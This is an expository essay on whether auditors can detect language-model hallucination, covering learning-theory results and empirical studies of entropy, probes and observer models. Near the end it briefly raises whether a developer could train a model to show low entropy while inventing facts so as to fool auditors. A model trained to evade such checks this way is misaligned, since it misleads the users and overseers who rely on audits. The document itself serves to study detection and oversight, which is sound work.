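Suppose a chatbot cites court decisions and the auditor has a growing list of genuine ones. If a citation isn't on the list, the chatbot may have invented it, or the decision may not have been added yet. Collecting more citations from the chatbot wouldn't help the auditor tell which. Knowing that the list was complete for a certain court and period would help, but that is more information than a set of true examples provides.

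Generation is easy on this collection because a generator can print even numbers forever and be right whichever candidate is K. It can keep to safe strings, but an auditor has to judge whatever the generator outputs. The generator loses this advantage if it must also cover all of K. Kalavasis and colleagues studied a large class of generators, including models that write one token at a time. They proved that if a collection is not identifiable, no generator in this class can both avoid false strings and eventually cover every unseen string of K.

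### Does random data help?

Nobody arranges reference material in the most harmful order, which is one objection to applying the theorem to real audits. Karbasi and colleagues reply that their results carry over to random examples by methods like those of Kalavasis and colleagues, who studied identification when each example is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The distribution gives every member of K a positive probability and everything else zero.

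Kalavasis and colleagues found a sharp divide. If the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, the probability of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples n. For any function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves

P(wrong guess after n examples) ≤ C · exp(−g(cn))

where C and c are positive constants that depend on the distribution. If the collection fails the condition, then for every learner there is a distribution under which the probability of a wrong guess does not go to zero.

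Random examples don't solve the auditor's problem, as the collection with the odd numbers shows. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 random examples and G is N. In one world, K is A₅₀. In another, K is N, but the odd numbers after the fiftieth have a combined probability of one in a million, and the examples otherwise follow the same distribution. The chance that any of these rare odd numbers appears in 10,000 draws is about 1%. The other 99% of the time, the auditor has the same evidence in both worlds, and the same verdict can't be right in both. The auditor must therefore be wrong at least 49% of the time in one of them. A few million examples would be enough to tell these two worlds apart, but not if the later odd numbers were a thousand times rarer. Random sampling means the order of the examples no longer matters, but the auditor still doesn't know how rare the missing truths might be.

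Even in a favorable collection, the constants can make the exponential guarantee useless. For the even numbers, for example, the learner that uses the smallest number seen is wrong until it sees a 2. If 2 has a probability of 1%, the chance that it is still missing after 500 examples is about 0.7%. If 2 has a probability of one in a million, the learner needs about 4.6 million examples to reduce that chance to 1%. The auditor doesn't know which case it is in.

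A learner could also hedge by naming several candidates at once. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* shows that, for any fixed number of guesses, the error still either falls exponentially or can't go to zero at any rate. Two guesses are enough for the collection with the odd numbers. The learner always guesses N, and its second guess is the even numbers plus the odd numbers up to the largest one seen. One of the two is eventually K. But narrowing K down to these two candidates doesn't help the auditor, because G hallucinates if K is the second guess and doesn't hallucinate if K is N.

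### Is the set of truths an arbitrary collection?

A more serious objection is that an auditor of a language model cares about only one kind of collection, the possible sets of true statements. This kind may have a helpful structure, even though few familiar collections satisfy Angluin's condition.

Deployed models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many strings. If the domain includes only these strings, there are finitely many possible sets K, and every finite collection is identifiable. In principle, then, the theorem says that auditing is possible. In practice, the wait may be hopeless. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with only two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears. This works in the limit, but no fixed number of examples is enough, because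 the adversary can hold back the strings of odd length for as long as it likes. (For generation, by contrast, they proved that every finite collection has a fixed number of distinct examples that is always enough.)

That example still has infinitely many strings. With a finite domain and random examples, the wait eventually ends, but the auditor may have to see every truth first. Suppose a generator can make 1,000 statements, and the truth of each is independent of the others. If all of them are true, the auditor can't rule out a hallucination until it has seen all 1,000, because any statement it hasn't seen could be false. If each example is drawn uniformly at random from the true statements, this takes about 7,500 draws on average. For a million statements, it takes about 14 million. By then the auditor has a complete list of truths, and a cleverer way of learning about K would not have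 helped.

Suppose every statement in the domain has a negation that is also in the domain, and exactly one of the two is true in each possible world. Then no candidate can strictly contain another, because the larger one would have to include some statement together with its negation. A learner therefore cannot over-generalize, so even the empty set is a tell-tale, and the learner can guess the first candidate that fits the examples. By the theorem, an auditor can then succeed with true examples alone.

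Questions with exactly one right answer have the same structure. The true example "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shows that "Sydney" is wrong, even if nobody has labeled "Sydney" as false. An answer key therefore contains far more information than a list of true statements that don't rule out any others, and an auditor can use it to identify wrong answers directly. When a question asks for any one item from an open-ended list, such as a paper on a certain subject, one right answer doesn't show that other answers are wrong.

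The argument from negation depends on the stream eventually including every true denial, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" or "No court decided a case with this name". Reference works contain few such statements, and they can't list in advance every paper or court case that a model might invent. Without the denials, the auditor again has only a list of truths that may or may not be complete. The theorem therefore applies best to open-ended lists, such as publications, court decisions, the side effects of a drug or the functions in a software library. It doesn't prove that true examples are useless for auditing factual claims in general.

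### Does it help to tolerate some errors?

The theorem is also about a very strict claim, that G contains no false string at all. Panigrahi and colleagues showed that allowing infinitely many errors lets generators succeed on some collections where they would otherwise fail, even if the share of errors has to shrink to zero. Tolerating some errors also helps the auditor. Suppose that G produces each output with a fixed probability, that the auditor knows these probabilities, and that the auditor only wants to know whether the hallucination rate is below a threshold β.

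At each step, the auditor can add up the probabilities of all the different outputs that have appeared among the true examples. Call this total the coverage. Everything it counts is true, so

hallucination rate ≤ 1 − coverage

The auditor says "at least β" until the coverage exceeds 1 − β, and "below β" from then on. If the rate is below β, the true outputs have a total probability above 1 − β, and so does some finite set of them. Every output in that set eventually appears among the examples, so the verdict becomes correct. If the rate is β or more, the coverage never exceeds 1 − β, so the verdict is correct from the start. This works for every K and doesn't require a list of candidates.

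Suppose the collection is again the one with the odd numbers, β is 5%, and the generator prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Once the numbers from 1 to 5 have appeared in the stream, the coverage is 31/32, or about 97%, so the rate is at most about 3%. The auditor still can't tell whether K is N, but the remaining odd numbers are too improbable to raise the rate to β. If K is the even numbers, the coverage never exceeds 1/3 and the auditor correctly says "at least β" forever.

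This doesn't answer the density question that Karbasi and colleagues left open. They ask what share of the strings in G is false, without assigning probabilities to the strings. When G is infinite, any finite number of true examples makes up a zero share of it, so coverage stays at zero however many examples are collected.

The method is also slow for long answers. A chatbot can word the same fact in a huge number of ways, and a reference collection may contain almost none of those wordings. Coverage then stays close to zero even if every answer is true. The auditor can match answers by meaning instead, but this requires a judge who can decide whether two texts make the same claim.

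High coverage proves that the hallucination rate is low, but low coverage doesn't prove that it is high, even when matching is easy. The generator may often produce falsehoods, or the reference collection may just be missing many truths, and an auditor with only true examples can't prove which.

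## Adding labelled falsehoods or an automatic checker

An auditor with only true examples often can't tell an invented output from a truth that is missing from the reference collection. Labels that mark strings as false remove this obstacle. Karbasi and colleagues proved that an auditor with such labels can succeed in the limit for every countable collection of candidate languages.

The only change is to the stream, which is now what Gold called an informant. Every string in the domain eventually appears with a correct label, "true" if it is in K and "false" if it isn't. The adversary still chooses the order and can delay any string for as long as it likes.

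### The procedure and its proof

At each step, the auditor checks whether G contains any of the strings labeled "false" so far. If G does, the auditor outputs "hallucinates". Otherwise it outputs "does not hallucinate".

If G ⊆ K, no string labelled "false" is in G, so the verdict is correct at every step. If G contains a false string w, then w appears in the stream, labelled "false", at some step t*. The auditor then finds that w is in G, so every verdict from t* onward is correct.

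This procedure is much simpler than auditing with true examples because the auditor doesn't have to work out what K is. The auditor ignores the strings labeled "true" and doesn't use the list of candidates, so the procedure works without one.

The previous section's impossible case shows what the labels add. In that case, G was N, the set of positive whole numbers, and K was either N or one of the sets Aₙ, where Aₙ contains all the even numbers and the first n odd numbers. The adversary won by withholding odd numbers.

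Suppose K is A₂ and the labeled stream begins 2, 4, 6, 1, 8, 3, 10, 5. The first seven strings are labeled "true", so the auditor wrongly outputs "does not hallucinate" for seven steps. The eighth string, 5, is labeled "false", and G contains 5, so every verdict from step 8 onward is correct. If K is N instead, every label is "true" and the auditor correctly outputs "does not hallucinate" forever. The adversary could list a billion even numbers before 5, but it must eventually list 5, and the label "false" then rules out N.

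### Accusations are final, but clean verdicts are not

With correct labels, an accusation is final, because later examples cannot make a false output true. The auditor therefore changes its verdict at most once. In the multiples case from the first section, the auditor had only true examples, and it accused a clean generator at step 4 and withdrew the accusation at step 5.

A verdict that a generator isn't hallucinating usually stays provisional, because the generator's only false output may be the next string in the stream or the billionth, and the auditor can't know when to stop waiting. Drawing labelled examples at random doesn't remove this problem. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that with randomly drawn true and false examples, a learner's chance of misidentifying K can fall exponentially for every countable collection, but the exponential rate can be very slow. If each example has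 a one-in-a-million chance of being the generator's only false output, the auditor still has a 5% chance of missing it after 3 million examples.

Even if the auditor knew exactly what K is, the clean verdict wouldn't be final. In the collection of multiples, the labels "1 is false" and "2 is true" prove that K is the even numbers, because only the multiples of 1 and the multiples of 2 contain 2, and the multiples of 1 also contain 1. But the auditor can ask about only one member of G at a time, and after a million queries G may still contain an odd number that the auditor hasn't tried.

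There is an exception when only finitely many strings are false. In the first section's collection with one missing number, an auditor that learns that 5 is false can conclude that everything else is true. It can then ask whether 5 is in G, and the answer settles permanently whether the generator hallucinates. The exception doesn't cover truth about the world, because a generator could say infinitely many false things.

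*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) studies when a generator can certify that its own outputs are valid. The generator may issue a certificate only if its outputs belong to every candidate that fits the evidence. In the collection with one missing number, true examples never justify a certificate, because any number that hasn't appeared could be the missing one. A membership query that finds the missing number does justify one. The paper also proves that for some collections, a learner can identify K from true examples alone but still can't certify its outputs, even with a membership query at every step. These results are for generators with access to their own full output sets, while an auditor has the additional problem of not knowing all of G.

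### Which falsehoods to label

The theorem supplies labels for the whole domain, but the proof uses only the falsehoods that are in G. A labelled falsehood that the generator never produces can't show that the generator is hallucinating. At most, it rules out some candidates for K, and it may rule out none.

Suppose we add the negative numbers to the domain in the impossible case, and no candidate contains any of them. The auditor sees every member of K and also learns that every negative number is false. These infinitely many correct labels don't help it tell the candidates apart, because the negative numbers are false under every candidate. The adversary can withhold the odd numbers and win as before. For a chatbot, a similar falsehood might be "Paris is a prime number", which the chatbot is unlikely to produce and which doesn't help the auditor judge the doubtful cases.

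Labels on the generator's own outputs are more useful than labels on falsehoods chosen at random. Suppose there are a billion false strings, of which the generator can produce 1,000. If an auditor labels 10,000 falsehoods chosen at random from the billion, the chance that the generator can produce any of them is about 1%. But if 5% of the generator's outputs are false, an auditor who labels 100 outputs drawn at random has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one falsehood.

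Research on identification also shows that the choice of falsehoods matters. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) surveys what learners gain from different kinds of negative examples. In one model, the learner sees every true example and a fixed number of falsehoods, which an adversary may choose. If every candidate lacks at least that many strings, the learner can identify only the collections that it could already identify from true examples alone. The same holds for auditing, because the learner built from an auditor in the previous section can pass the extra falsehoods to the auditor.

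Two falsehoods chosen by a helpful teacher are enough to identify any language whose members a program can list, because the teacher can encode a description of the language in the choice of strings. This coding trick has little to do with auditing. A random falsehood can also be enough in special cases. In Jain and Kinber's example, a single random falsehood almost certainly identifies K because almost every false string contains a code number for it, but ordinary false statements contain no such code.

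In the most relevant model, whenever the learner's current guess contains a false string, a teacher shows it one such string as a counterexample. Together with the true examples, these counterexamples are enough to identify K in every collection for which a program can tell whether a given string is in a given candidate. The counterexamples come from the learner's guess, just as the useful labels in an audit come from the generator's outputs. Asking for a counterexample is the same as asking whether the guess is contained in K, which is the containment test.

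### Partial and faulty feedback

Most theoretical work on weaker feedback concerns identification or generation. If some kind of feedback lets a learner identify K, it also lets an auditor succeed, because the auditor can test G against the learner's guess. If identification is impossible, auditing is impossible too, provided that the feedback would eventually rule out every candidate that is a proper subset of K. The construction that turns an auditor into a learner needs this condition. Results about generation, an easier task, don't apply to auditing.

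A result on harmful content shows why the condition matters. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026), a learner sees examples of K and examples of a harmful set H, which may overlap with K. It has to identify the safe strings, meaging those in K but not in H. The paper proves that this can be impossible. In the collection used for the proof, K is the set of all integers, so the stream eventually labels every unsafe string as harmful. The paper attributes the difficulty to missing negative examples, but the learner actually lacks reliable positive evidence, because the stream never confirms that a string is safe and a string shown as a member of K may later be labelled harmful. Auditing is easier on the same stream, because an auditor can succeed by accusing G as soon as one of G's strings is labelled harmful.

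#### Pairs with one true string

Li and colleagues studied feedback that consists of pairs of strings, where exactly one string in each pair is true but the learner isn't told which. Suppose K is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, and the pairs are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. Both candidates fit every pair. If G is the even numbers, its outputs are either all true or all false, and the auditor can't tell which. A single example known to be true would show which candidate is K.

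Error-free pairs identify strictly fewer collections than true examples do, leaving aside candidates that are empty or contain the whole domain, for which no such pairs exist. This carries over to auditing because the pairs eventually rule out every candidate that is a proper subset of K. Such a candidate lacks some true string. That string must appear in a pair with a false one, and the candidate contains neither.

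When the feedback contains errors, pairs can be better than true examples. In the collection with one missing number, a single false string among the true examples makes identification impossible. But every correct pair includes the missing number, because it is the only false string. A learner can count, for each number, how many pairs don't contain it, and guess the number with the lowest count. The count for the missing number never exceeds the number of faulty pairs, while every other count grows without limit. The learner succeeds for any finite number of faulty pairs and doesn't need to know how many there are.

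For other collections, the tolerance depends on how much the candidates overlap. If up to k pairs may be faulty, two candidates must together cover the domain and share at least 2k + 1 strings when neither contains the other. With only 2k shared strings, the adversary can arrange the stream so that k pairs are faulty under one candidate and a different k are faulty under the other, so both remain possible. When one candidate contains the other, they must satisfy a similarly strengthened version of Angluin's tell-tale condition.

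No learner can succeed if the number of faulty pairs can grow without limit, however slowly. Any two candidates then share a possible stream, so an auditor fails too. Generation is much more robust. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* that it remains possible for every countable collection if the share of contaminated examples tends to zero. Errors at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meet this condition, but faulty pairs at those steps would defeat every auditor that has to distinguish two candidates.

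#### Wrong labels

Karbasi and colleagues left open whether auditing still works when some labels are wrong. It can fail if each string gets only one label and a single label may be wrong. Suppose K is either the even numbers or the even numbers together with the number 1, and G contains only 1. A "false" label on 1 fits both candidates, so the auditor can't tell whether G hallucinates. Repeated labeling would solve this problem if every string kept receiving labels and only finitely many were wrong, because the auditor could go by the latest label on each string.

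An accusation of hallucination is therefore conclusive only if the label behind it is correct. Suppose a human expert wrongly rejects 1% of true answers, independently each time. If a generator gives 1,000 true answers, the expert will reject about ten of them, and the chance of rejecting none is about 1 in 23,000. An auditor who accuses a generator after one rejection would almost certainly accuse this one wrongly, so someone should recheck each rejection.

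### A limited number of questions

An auditor may also be able to choose which strings to ask about. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that asking whether one string is in K at each step is enough to identify K in every countable collection. The learner asks about x₁, x₂, x₃, … in order and guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the answers and examples. An auditor can ask in the same order and check whether each false string is in G. If the first false output is at position i* in the numbering, the auditor finds it by step i* and the adversary can no longer delay this, although the auditor doesn't know i* in advance.

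A fixed number of queries gives no such guarantee. Bai and colleagues proved that if a generator can succeed with at most i queries, another can succeed with none. The second generator reruns the first from the beginning at every step. When the first queries a string, the second uses the answer "yes" if the string has already appeared among the true examples and "no" otherwise. Some of these answers are wrong at first, and correcting one can change the queries that follow. But with at most i queries, only finitely many corrections are possible, after which all the answers are right.

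The argument doesn't depend on what the algorithm outputs, so it also applies to an auditor's verdicts. An auditor with true examples and 1,000 questions can guarantee success in the limit only on collections where it could succeed without any questions. In the collection with the odd numbers, for example, the adversary can answer "true" to all 1,000 questions without revealing whether the odd numbers ever stop. The same 1,000 labels could give a useful estimate of the hallucination rate, but that wouldn't guarantee success in the limit.

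### Does the theorem support training on human feedback?

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their theorem provides theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers people would rate highly. The theorem shows that labeled falsehoods can provide information that no number of true examples can, but it is weak evidence for the training method.

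The theorem assumes that every string eventually receives a label, but human feedback covers only a finite number of answers. The result on limited questions shows that a fixed number of labels may guarantee nothing. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples needed as an open question.

The theorem also concerns auditing rather than training. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator eventually stops making errors without seeing any labeled falsehoods. Such labels help more when a generator must also cover all of K, because they make it possible to identify K. Even for auditing, Karbasi and colleagues go too far in calling explicit expert feedback "fundamentally necessary". True examples are enough when the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, and an auditor with an answer key can detect wrong answers that nobody has labeled.

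A rater who prefers one answer to another hasn't labelled either as true or false. Both may be false, and the rater may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest "I don't know". Training on human feedback may well reduce hallucinations, but experiments would have to show that it does. The theorem shows only that enough correct labels would let an auditor detect hallucinations in the limit.

### Targets that a program can check

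For some kinds of output, a program can provide the labels. If the program can decide whether any given string is in K, the auditor can check the generator's outputs without a human expert or a list of candidates, though a finding of no hallucination is still provisional.

A developer can get a stronger guarantee by running the checker on every output and blocking those that fail. If the checker works correctly, the combined system then produces only outputs in K. The checker's K may still differ from the set that users care about.

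| Output | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Code that must compile | The code obeys the rules that the compiler enforces | Whether the code does what the user asked |
| A reference found in a catalogue | A matching work is on record | Whether the work supports the claim |

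Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. A person no longer has to check the proof, which may be thousands of times longer than the statement, but someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. A statement can also be provable only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, one can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. The reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, since a false axiom can make any statement provable.

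If a proof fails the check, the statement may still be true. Here K is the set of valid proofs rather than true statements, so the share of failed proofs isn't the share of false mathematical claims.

A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks certain rules. Many compilers will catch a call to a function that doesn't exist, a common kind of invention in generated code. In languages such as Python, this error may show up only when the program reaches that line. Code can also compile and still be wrong, for instance if a function that should average a list divides by one more than the number of items. Nor does a failure prove that the function was invented, since it may exist in a different version of the library. Running tests catches more mistakes, but only for the inputs tested.

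A catalogue is a weaker checker because it is a searchable list of true examples, so a reference that isn't in it may be invented or just unlisted. A complete register removes this ambiguity, but only for what it registers. For example, if a model gives a DOI (an identifier assigned to publications) that isn't registered, the DOI is wrong, but the publication may still exist.

Confirming that a reference exists does not show whether it supports the claim, which matters more. Suppose a chatbot says a drug is safe for children and cites a real trial that included only adults. The reference passes because its title, authors and journal match the catalogue. Someone has to compare the trial with the claim to find the error.

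## Choosing what to observe of the generator

Reference material gives the auditor evidence about K, but an audit also needs evidence about G. In the mathematical model, the auditor gets this evidence through membership queries, but there are other ways to get it. Most auditors of deployed models can only send prompts and read the answers, while the developer can also inspect the calculations behind each answer.

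| Access | What the auditor learns | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite batch of text | A fixed number of outputs | Anyone with saved answers |
| Endless stream of text | Outputs without end, in which every member of G eventually appears | Roughly, anyone who can keep sampling |
| Membership queries | Whether the generator can output x, for any x | Anyone who can compute the probability of any string |
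| Token probabilities | How probable each possible next token is | Holders of the weights, and in part users of interfaces that report probabilities |
| Hidden states | The numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token | Holders of the weights |

Each form of access gives the auditor at least as much information as the ones above it. Given the model's weights, the last layer's hidden states determine the token probabilities, which determine the strings the generator can output.

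A finite batch is the only form of observation that makes it impossible for the auditor to succeed in the limit. Suppose the auditor knows that K is the even numbers and has a batch consisting of 2, 4, 6 and 8. G could be the even numbers or all the numbers, and the auditor could not tell which from any further evidence about K.

### An endless stream serves as well as queries

Karbasi and colleagues let their auditor make membership queries to G, but both of their detection procedures also work if the auditor only sees a stream of outputs.

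With labeled falsehoods, the auditor keeps a list of the strings labeled "false" and a list of the outputs seen so far. It says "hallucinates" once some string is on both lists. If G ⊆ K, no string is ever on both. If G contains a false string w, then w is labeled "false" at some step s and is output at some step u, so the verdict is correct from the later of s and u onward.

With only true examples, the auditor needs a learner that identifies K, as before. The auditor returns "hallucinates" if any output seen so far is outside the learner's current guess. The guess is correct from some step t* onward, so from then on the auditor never returns "hallucinates" for a clean generator, and always does for a hallucinating one once it has seen a false output.

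In the first section's example, K was the even numbers and the learner guessed it from step 5 onward. Suppose G is the multiples of 3 and its outputs begin 6, 12, 18, 3. The false output 3 appears at step 4, so the verdicts are correct from step 5. If the generator printed only even multiples until step 1,000, the auditor would have to wait until then to detect the hallucination.

Conversely, an auditor with queries can produce a stream by asking whether x₁ is in G, then x₂, then x₃ and so on, and writing down each string that gets a "yes". It can therefore imitate any auditor that uses a stream, so queries succeed on every collection where a stream does. The two forms of access allow success in the limit on exactly the same collections.

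They still differ at any finite step, because a stream never shows that a string is not in G. In the collection with one missing number, an auditor that knows the missing number can check with a single query whether G contains it, while an auditor with a stream can only wait for it to appear.

Sampling can also take a long time to reveal an error. If a model gives a certain false answer with probability 1 in 22,000, an auditor who samples 22,000 answers still has a 37% chance of never seeing it. A membership query would find it at once, but such queries are of limited use because, under ordinary sampling, every query about a string within the model's maximum length gets a "yes".

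A deployed model provides the required stream only approximately. If its weights and settings stay fixed, repeatedly sampling a given prompt will eventually produce every possible answer with probability 1. But the auditor would have to keep returning to every possible prompt, and the developer may replace the model in the meantime, which would mix the outputs of several generators in the stream.

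### When can a program answer "can it output x?"

Even with a generator's full code, a program can't always answer a membership query. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever finishes, which no program can solve in general. For example, suppose a generator runs another program and prints "done" only if that program finishes. Deciding whether "done" is in G then requires deciding whether the other program finishes.

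The problem disappears for generators that write one token at a time, provided that the computation for each token always finishes. To find out whether such a generator can output a string, a program goes through the string and computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it:

P(w₁ | start) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If we count the end-of-text marker as the last token, the generator can output the string if and only if this product is above zero. The method also works with top-k and nucleus sampling, which set some of the factors to zero. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to systems that consult other models or run code between tokens, as long as every step finishes.

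Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 70%, "Melbourne" 20% and "Sydney" 10%, and the software samples only from the top two. An auditor who can see the probabilities and the sampling rule knows that "Sydney" is impossible here, but one who sees only the answers couldn't be certain of that even after a thousand answers without "Sydney".

Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem about generators requires only that such a program exist, and they stress that users don't need access to it. But an auditor who wants the program's answers has to run it, and so needs the token probabilities.

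### Why look inside the generator at all?

If a stream of text gives the auditor enough information about G in the limit, probabilities and hidden states can't make an impossible audit possible. But the mathematical model allows G to be any set, so details about G give no information about K. A real language model has learned from mostly true text, so how it arrives at an answer may be evidence of whether the answer is true. A model that spreads its probability over ten dates is probably less reliable than one that puts most of it on a single date.

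Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, go further and argue that such internal evidence is necessary. They claim that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions.

### Two worlds with and without Dr Yamamoto's study

In their example, a user asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to report the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and to decline in world B, where it does not.

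The first theorem concerns a model whose response depends only on the question q. Let π(r | q) be the probability that it gives response r. Mason and Anand call the model honest, with margin ε, if

- π(correct answer | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world A, and
- π(decline | q) ≥ 1 − ε in world B.

The model receives the same question in both worlds, so its response probabilities are the same. To be honest in both, it would have to give two different responses, each with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities would add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 when ε is below one half, so no such model exists for those values of ε. With ε at 10%, the model would have to answer at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time.

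The second theorem gives the model retrieved documents, which may differ between the worlds. The model could in principle answer in A and decline in B, but it would have to learn this from a supervisor's rewards. The supervisor has a budget for checking each answer, and Mason and Anand assume that checking some plausible answer about the study would exceed it in either world. The supervisor then sees only the question and the answer, which are the same in both worlds, and gives the same reward. The training updates are therefore the same, and Mason and Anand conclude that the model can't learn to behave differently in the two worlds.

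They add that stacking supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on, because no later supervisor can recover information an earlier one lacked. They exclude from this claim arrangements in which a later supervisor goes back to the original output or receives additional evidence, such as a record of what the model retrieved.

### How far the two theorems reach

The first theorem is correct, but it limits the generator rather than the auditor. The limit would apply whatever the auditor observed, even all of the model's token probabilities, because a model whose output depends only on the question assigns the same probabilities in both worlds.

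The theorem also holds the model fixed while the world changes. If Dr Yamamoto's study existed, the training data might include it, and training would then produce a different model. The theorem therefore rules out honesty only about facts that have influenced neither the model's training nor its input. Mason and Anand say the result still holds with retrieval as long as the system releases only text. But retrieved documents let the response depend on the world, and under their own definition, a model with retrieval can behave differently in A and B.

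The second theorem shows that the model's updates are identical, but this doesn't guarantee identical behavior. Suppose the supervisor can easily check questions about famous studies, and rewards the model for answering when the retrieved documents contain the study and for declining when they don't. The model may learn this as a general rule and apply it to the question about Dr Yamamoto, although nobody checks that answer. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it considers only the updates from the answer that takes too much effort to check. Mason and Anand acknowledge that their computer-checked proof covers only the claim that the updates are identical, and that the rest of their argument is informal. They also restrict the result to supervision after deployment, which is odd for a theorem about learning.

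Neither theorem limits an auditor who has outside evidence. The first doesn't apply to someone who can look for the study in a catalogue or write to Dr Yamamoto's university. The second assumes that checking an answer takes more than the budget allows, but an audit can usually spend more time on each answer than live monitoring can. A monitor may have one second for each of a million answers, while an auditor who samples 200 answers and spends half an hour on each needs 100 hours.

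The argument does apply to an auditor who has one answer and no other evidence. If the same text could come from either world, reading it more carefully won't show which world is real. Invented answers may still differ from true ones on average, for example in length or in how confident they sound, and experiments can test whether they do.

### What confidence and token probabilities revealed

Mason and Anand put 200 questions to each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, collecting 800 answers. Half of the questions had known answers, some of them surprising, such as the fact that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other half asked about invented people, papers, events and citations, or about things nobody could know, so the correct response was to decline.

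Each signal was measured by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The confidence that the models reported when asked had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that they tended to report *more* confidence when they were wrong.

An AUC below 0.5 is still informative, because an auditor can reverse the ranking. Doing so here changes these figures to between 0.64 and 0.72, so the text did carry a signal. But the auditor has to know when to reverse the ranking. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of similar size on ordinary factual questions and found an average AUC of 0.700 for stated confidence without any reversal. An auditor therefore needs some labeled answers from the model being audited before using its stated confidence.

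The main internal signal in Mason and Anand's study was per-token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v

Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% to 1% split has about 0.08 bits. Entropy had a pooled AUC of 0.757, while no single text feature exceeded 0.70.

The 0.757 measures how well entropy separates questions with a known answer from questions without one, not true outputs from false ones. This is related to detecting hallucination but isn't the same thing, because a response that correctly declined to describe an invented disease was still counted as "unknowable". The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. The text and one figure caption associate inventions with low entropy, but another caption associates plausible inventions with high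 entropy.

In a second test, closer to an auditor's needs, Mason and Anand used each signal to choose which answers to check, and replaced any invented answers they found with a refusal. The table shows the share of responses that were correct afterward. The row for random checks is calculated by assuming that every check of a wrong answer corrects it.

| How the checks were chosen | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
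|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By response length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy beat answer length by 2.5, 3.9 and 2.6 percentage points, or about 20 to 31 of the 800 answers. But length was a weak baseline, because Mason and Anand had balanced the test set so that right and wrong answers within each category had similar lengths. The comparison shows that entropy helps in choosing which answers to check, but not that it beats the best text-only method.

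Entropy failed on citations, flagging real ones more often than invented ones. A model can fluently write a reference such as "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling any real paper, so invented citations had low entropy. Real citations required specific details, which the models generated with higher entropy. The last row therefore uses a lookup for citations, which checks whether the cited source exists. The lookup improved the results at the two larger budgets but not at 10%.

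Other experiments disagree about how useful token probabilities are:

- In *The First Token Knows*, confidence computed from the first token of the answer had an average AUC of 0.820, well above the 0.700 for stated confidence.
- *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports AUCs of only 0.411 to 0.497 for scores based on token probability and entropy, with two 7-billion-parameter models.
- *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared a token-probability score with a simple measure of word overlap between repeated answers. On one small model, word overlap was ahead by 0.836 to 0.718, and on another the token score was ahead by 0.887 to 0.873. With 200 questions per model, the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

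The usefulness of token probabilities seems to depend on the model, the questions and how the score is calculated. An auditor can't assume that a score validated on one model will work on another.

Auditors may also lack access to token probabilities. According to Mason and Anand, early commercial interfaces reported them, but those of current leading models typically return only text. Cost is probably not the main reason for withholding this information, since exporting entropy added only about 2.4% to the cost of running Mason and Anand's models. They also leave open whether a developer could train a model to show low entropy while inventing facts, which would matter if the audited company had an incentive to do so.

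### Can another model do the looking?

The entropy results suggest that the auditor may not need the generator's own internals. Entropy on the same questions had a rank correlation of 0.76 across the four models, so much of the signal came from the question, and an auditor could have measured it on a different model.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, apply this idea to hidden states. Their generators answer questions, summarize texts or describe data, in each case using documents supplied with the prompt. A separate "observer" model then reads the documents, the question and the finished response, but writes nothing. The method has three steps:

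1. Take the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, for the tokens of the response only.
2. Average them into a single list of numbers.
3. Use a simple classifier, called a probe, to turn this list into a probability that the documents don't support the response.

The method needs only the generator's text, so it also works for a model whose internals are secret. The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 responses in which people had marked unsupported passages, and tested it on 2,700 others from six generators. Four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters gave AUCs between 0.879 and 0.894. A detector trained to mark unsupported passages had an AUC of 0.864 alone and 0.924 when its score was averaged with the largest observer's.

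Asking an observer directly whether the response contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with AUCs from 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one prompt and didn't tune it, so better prompting might narrow the gap.

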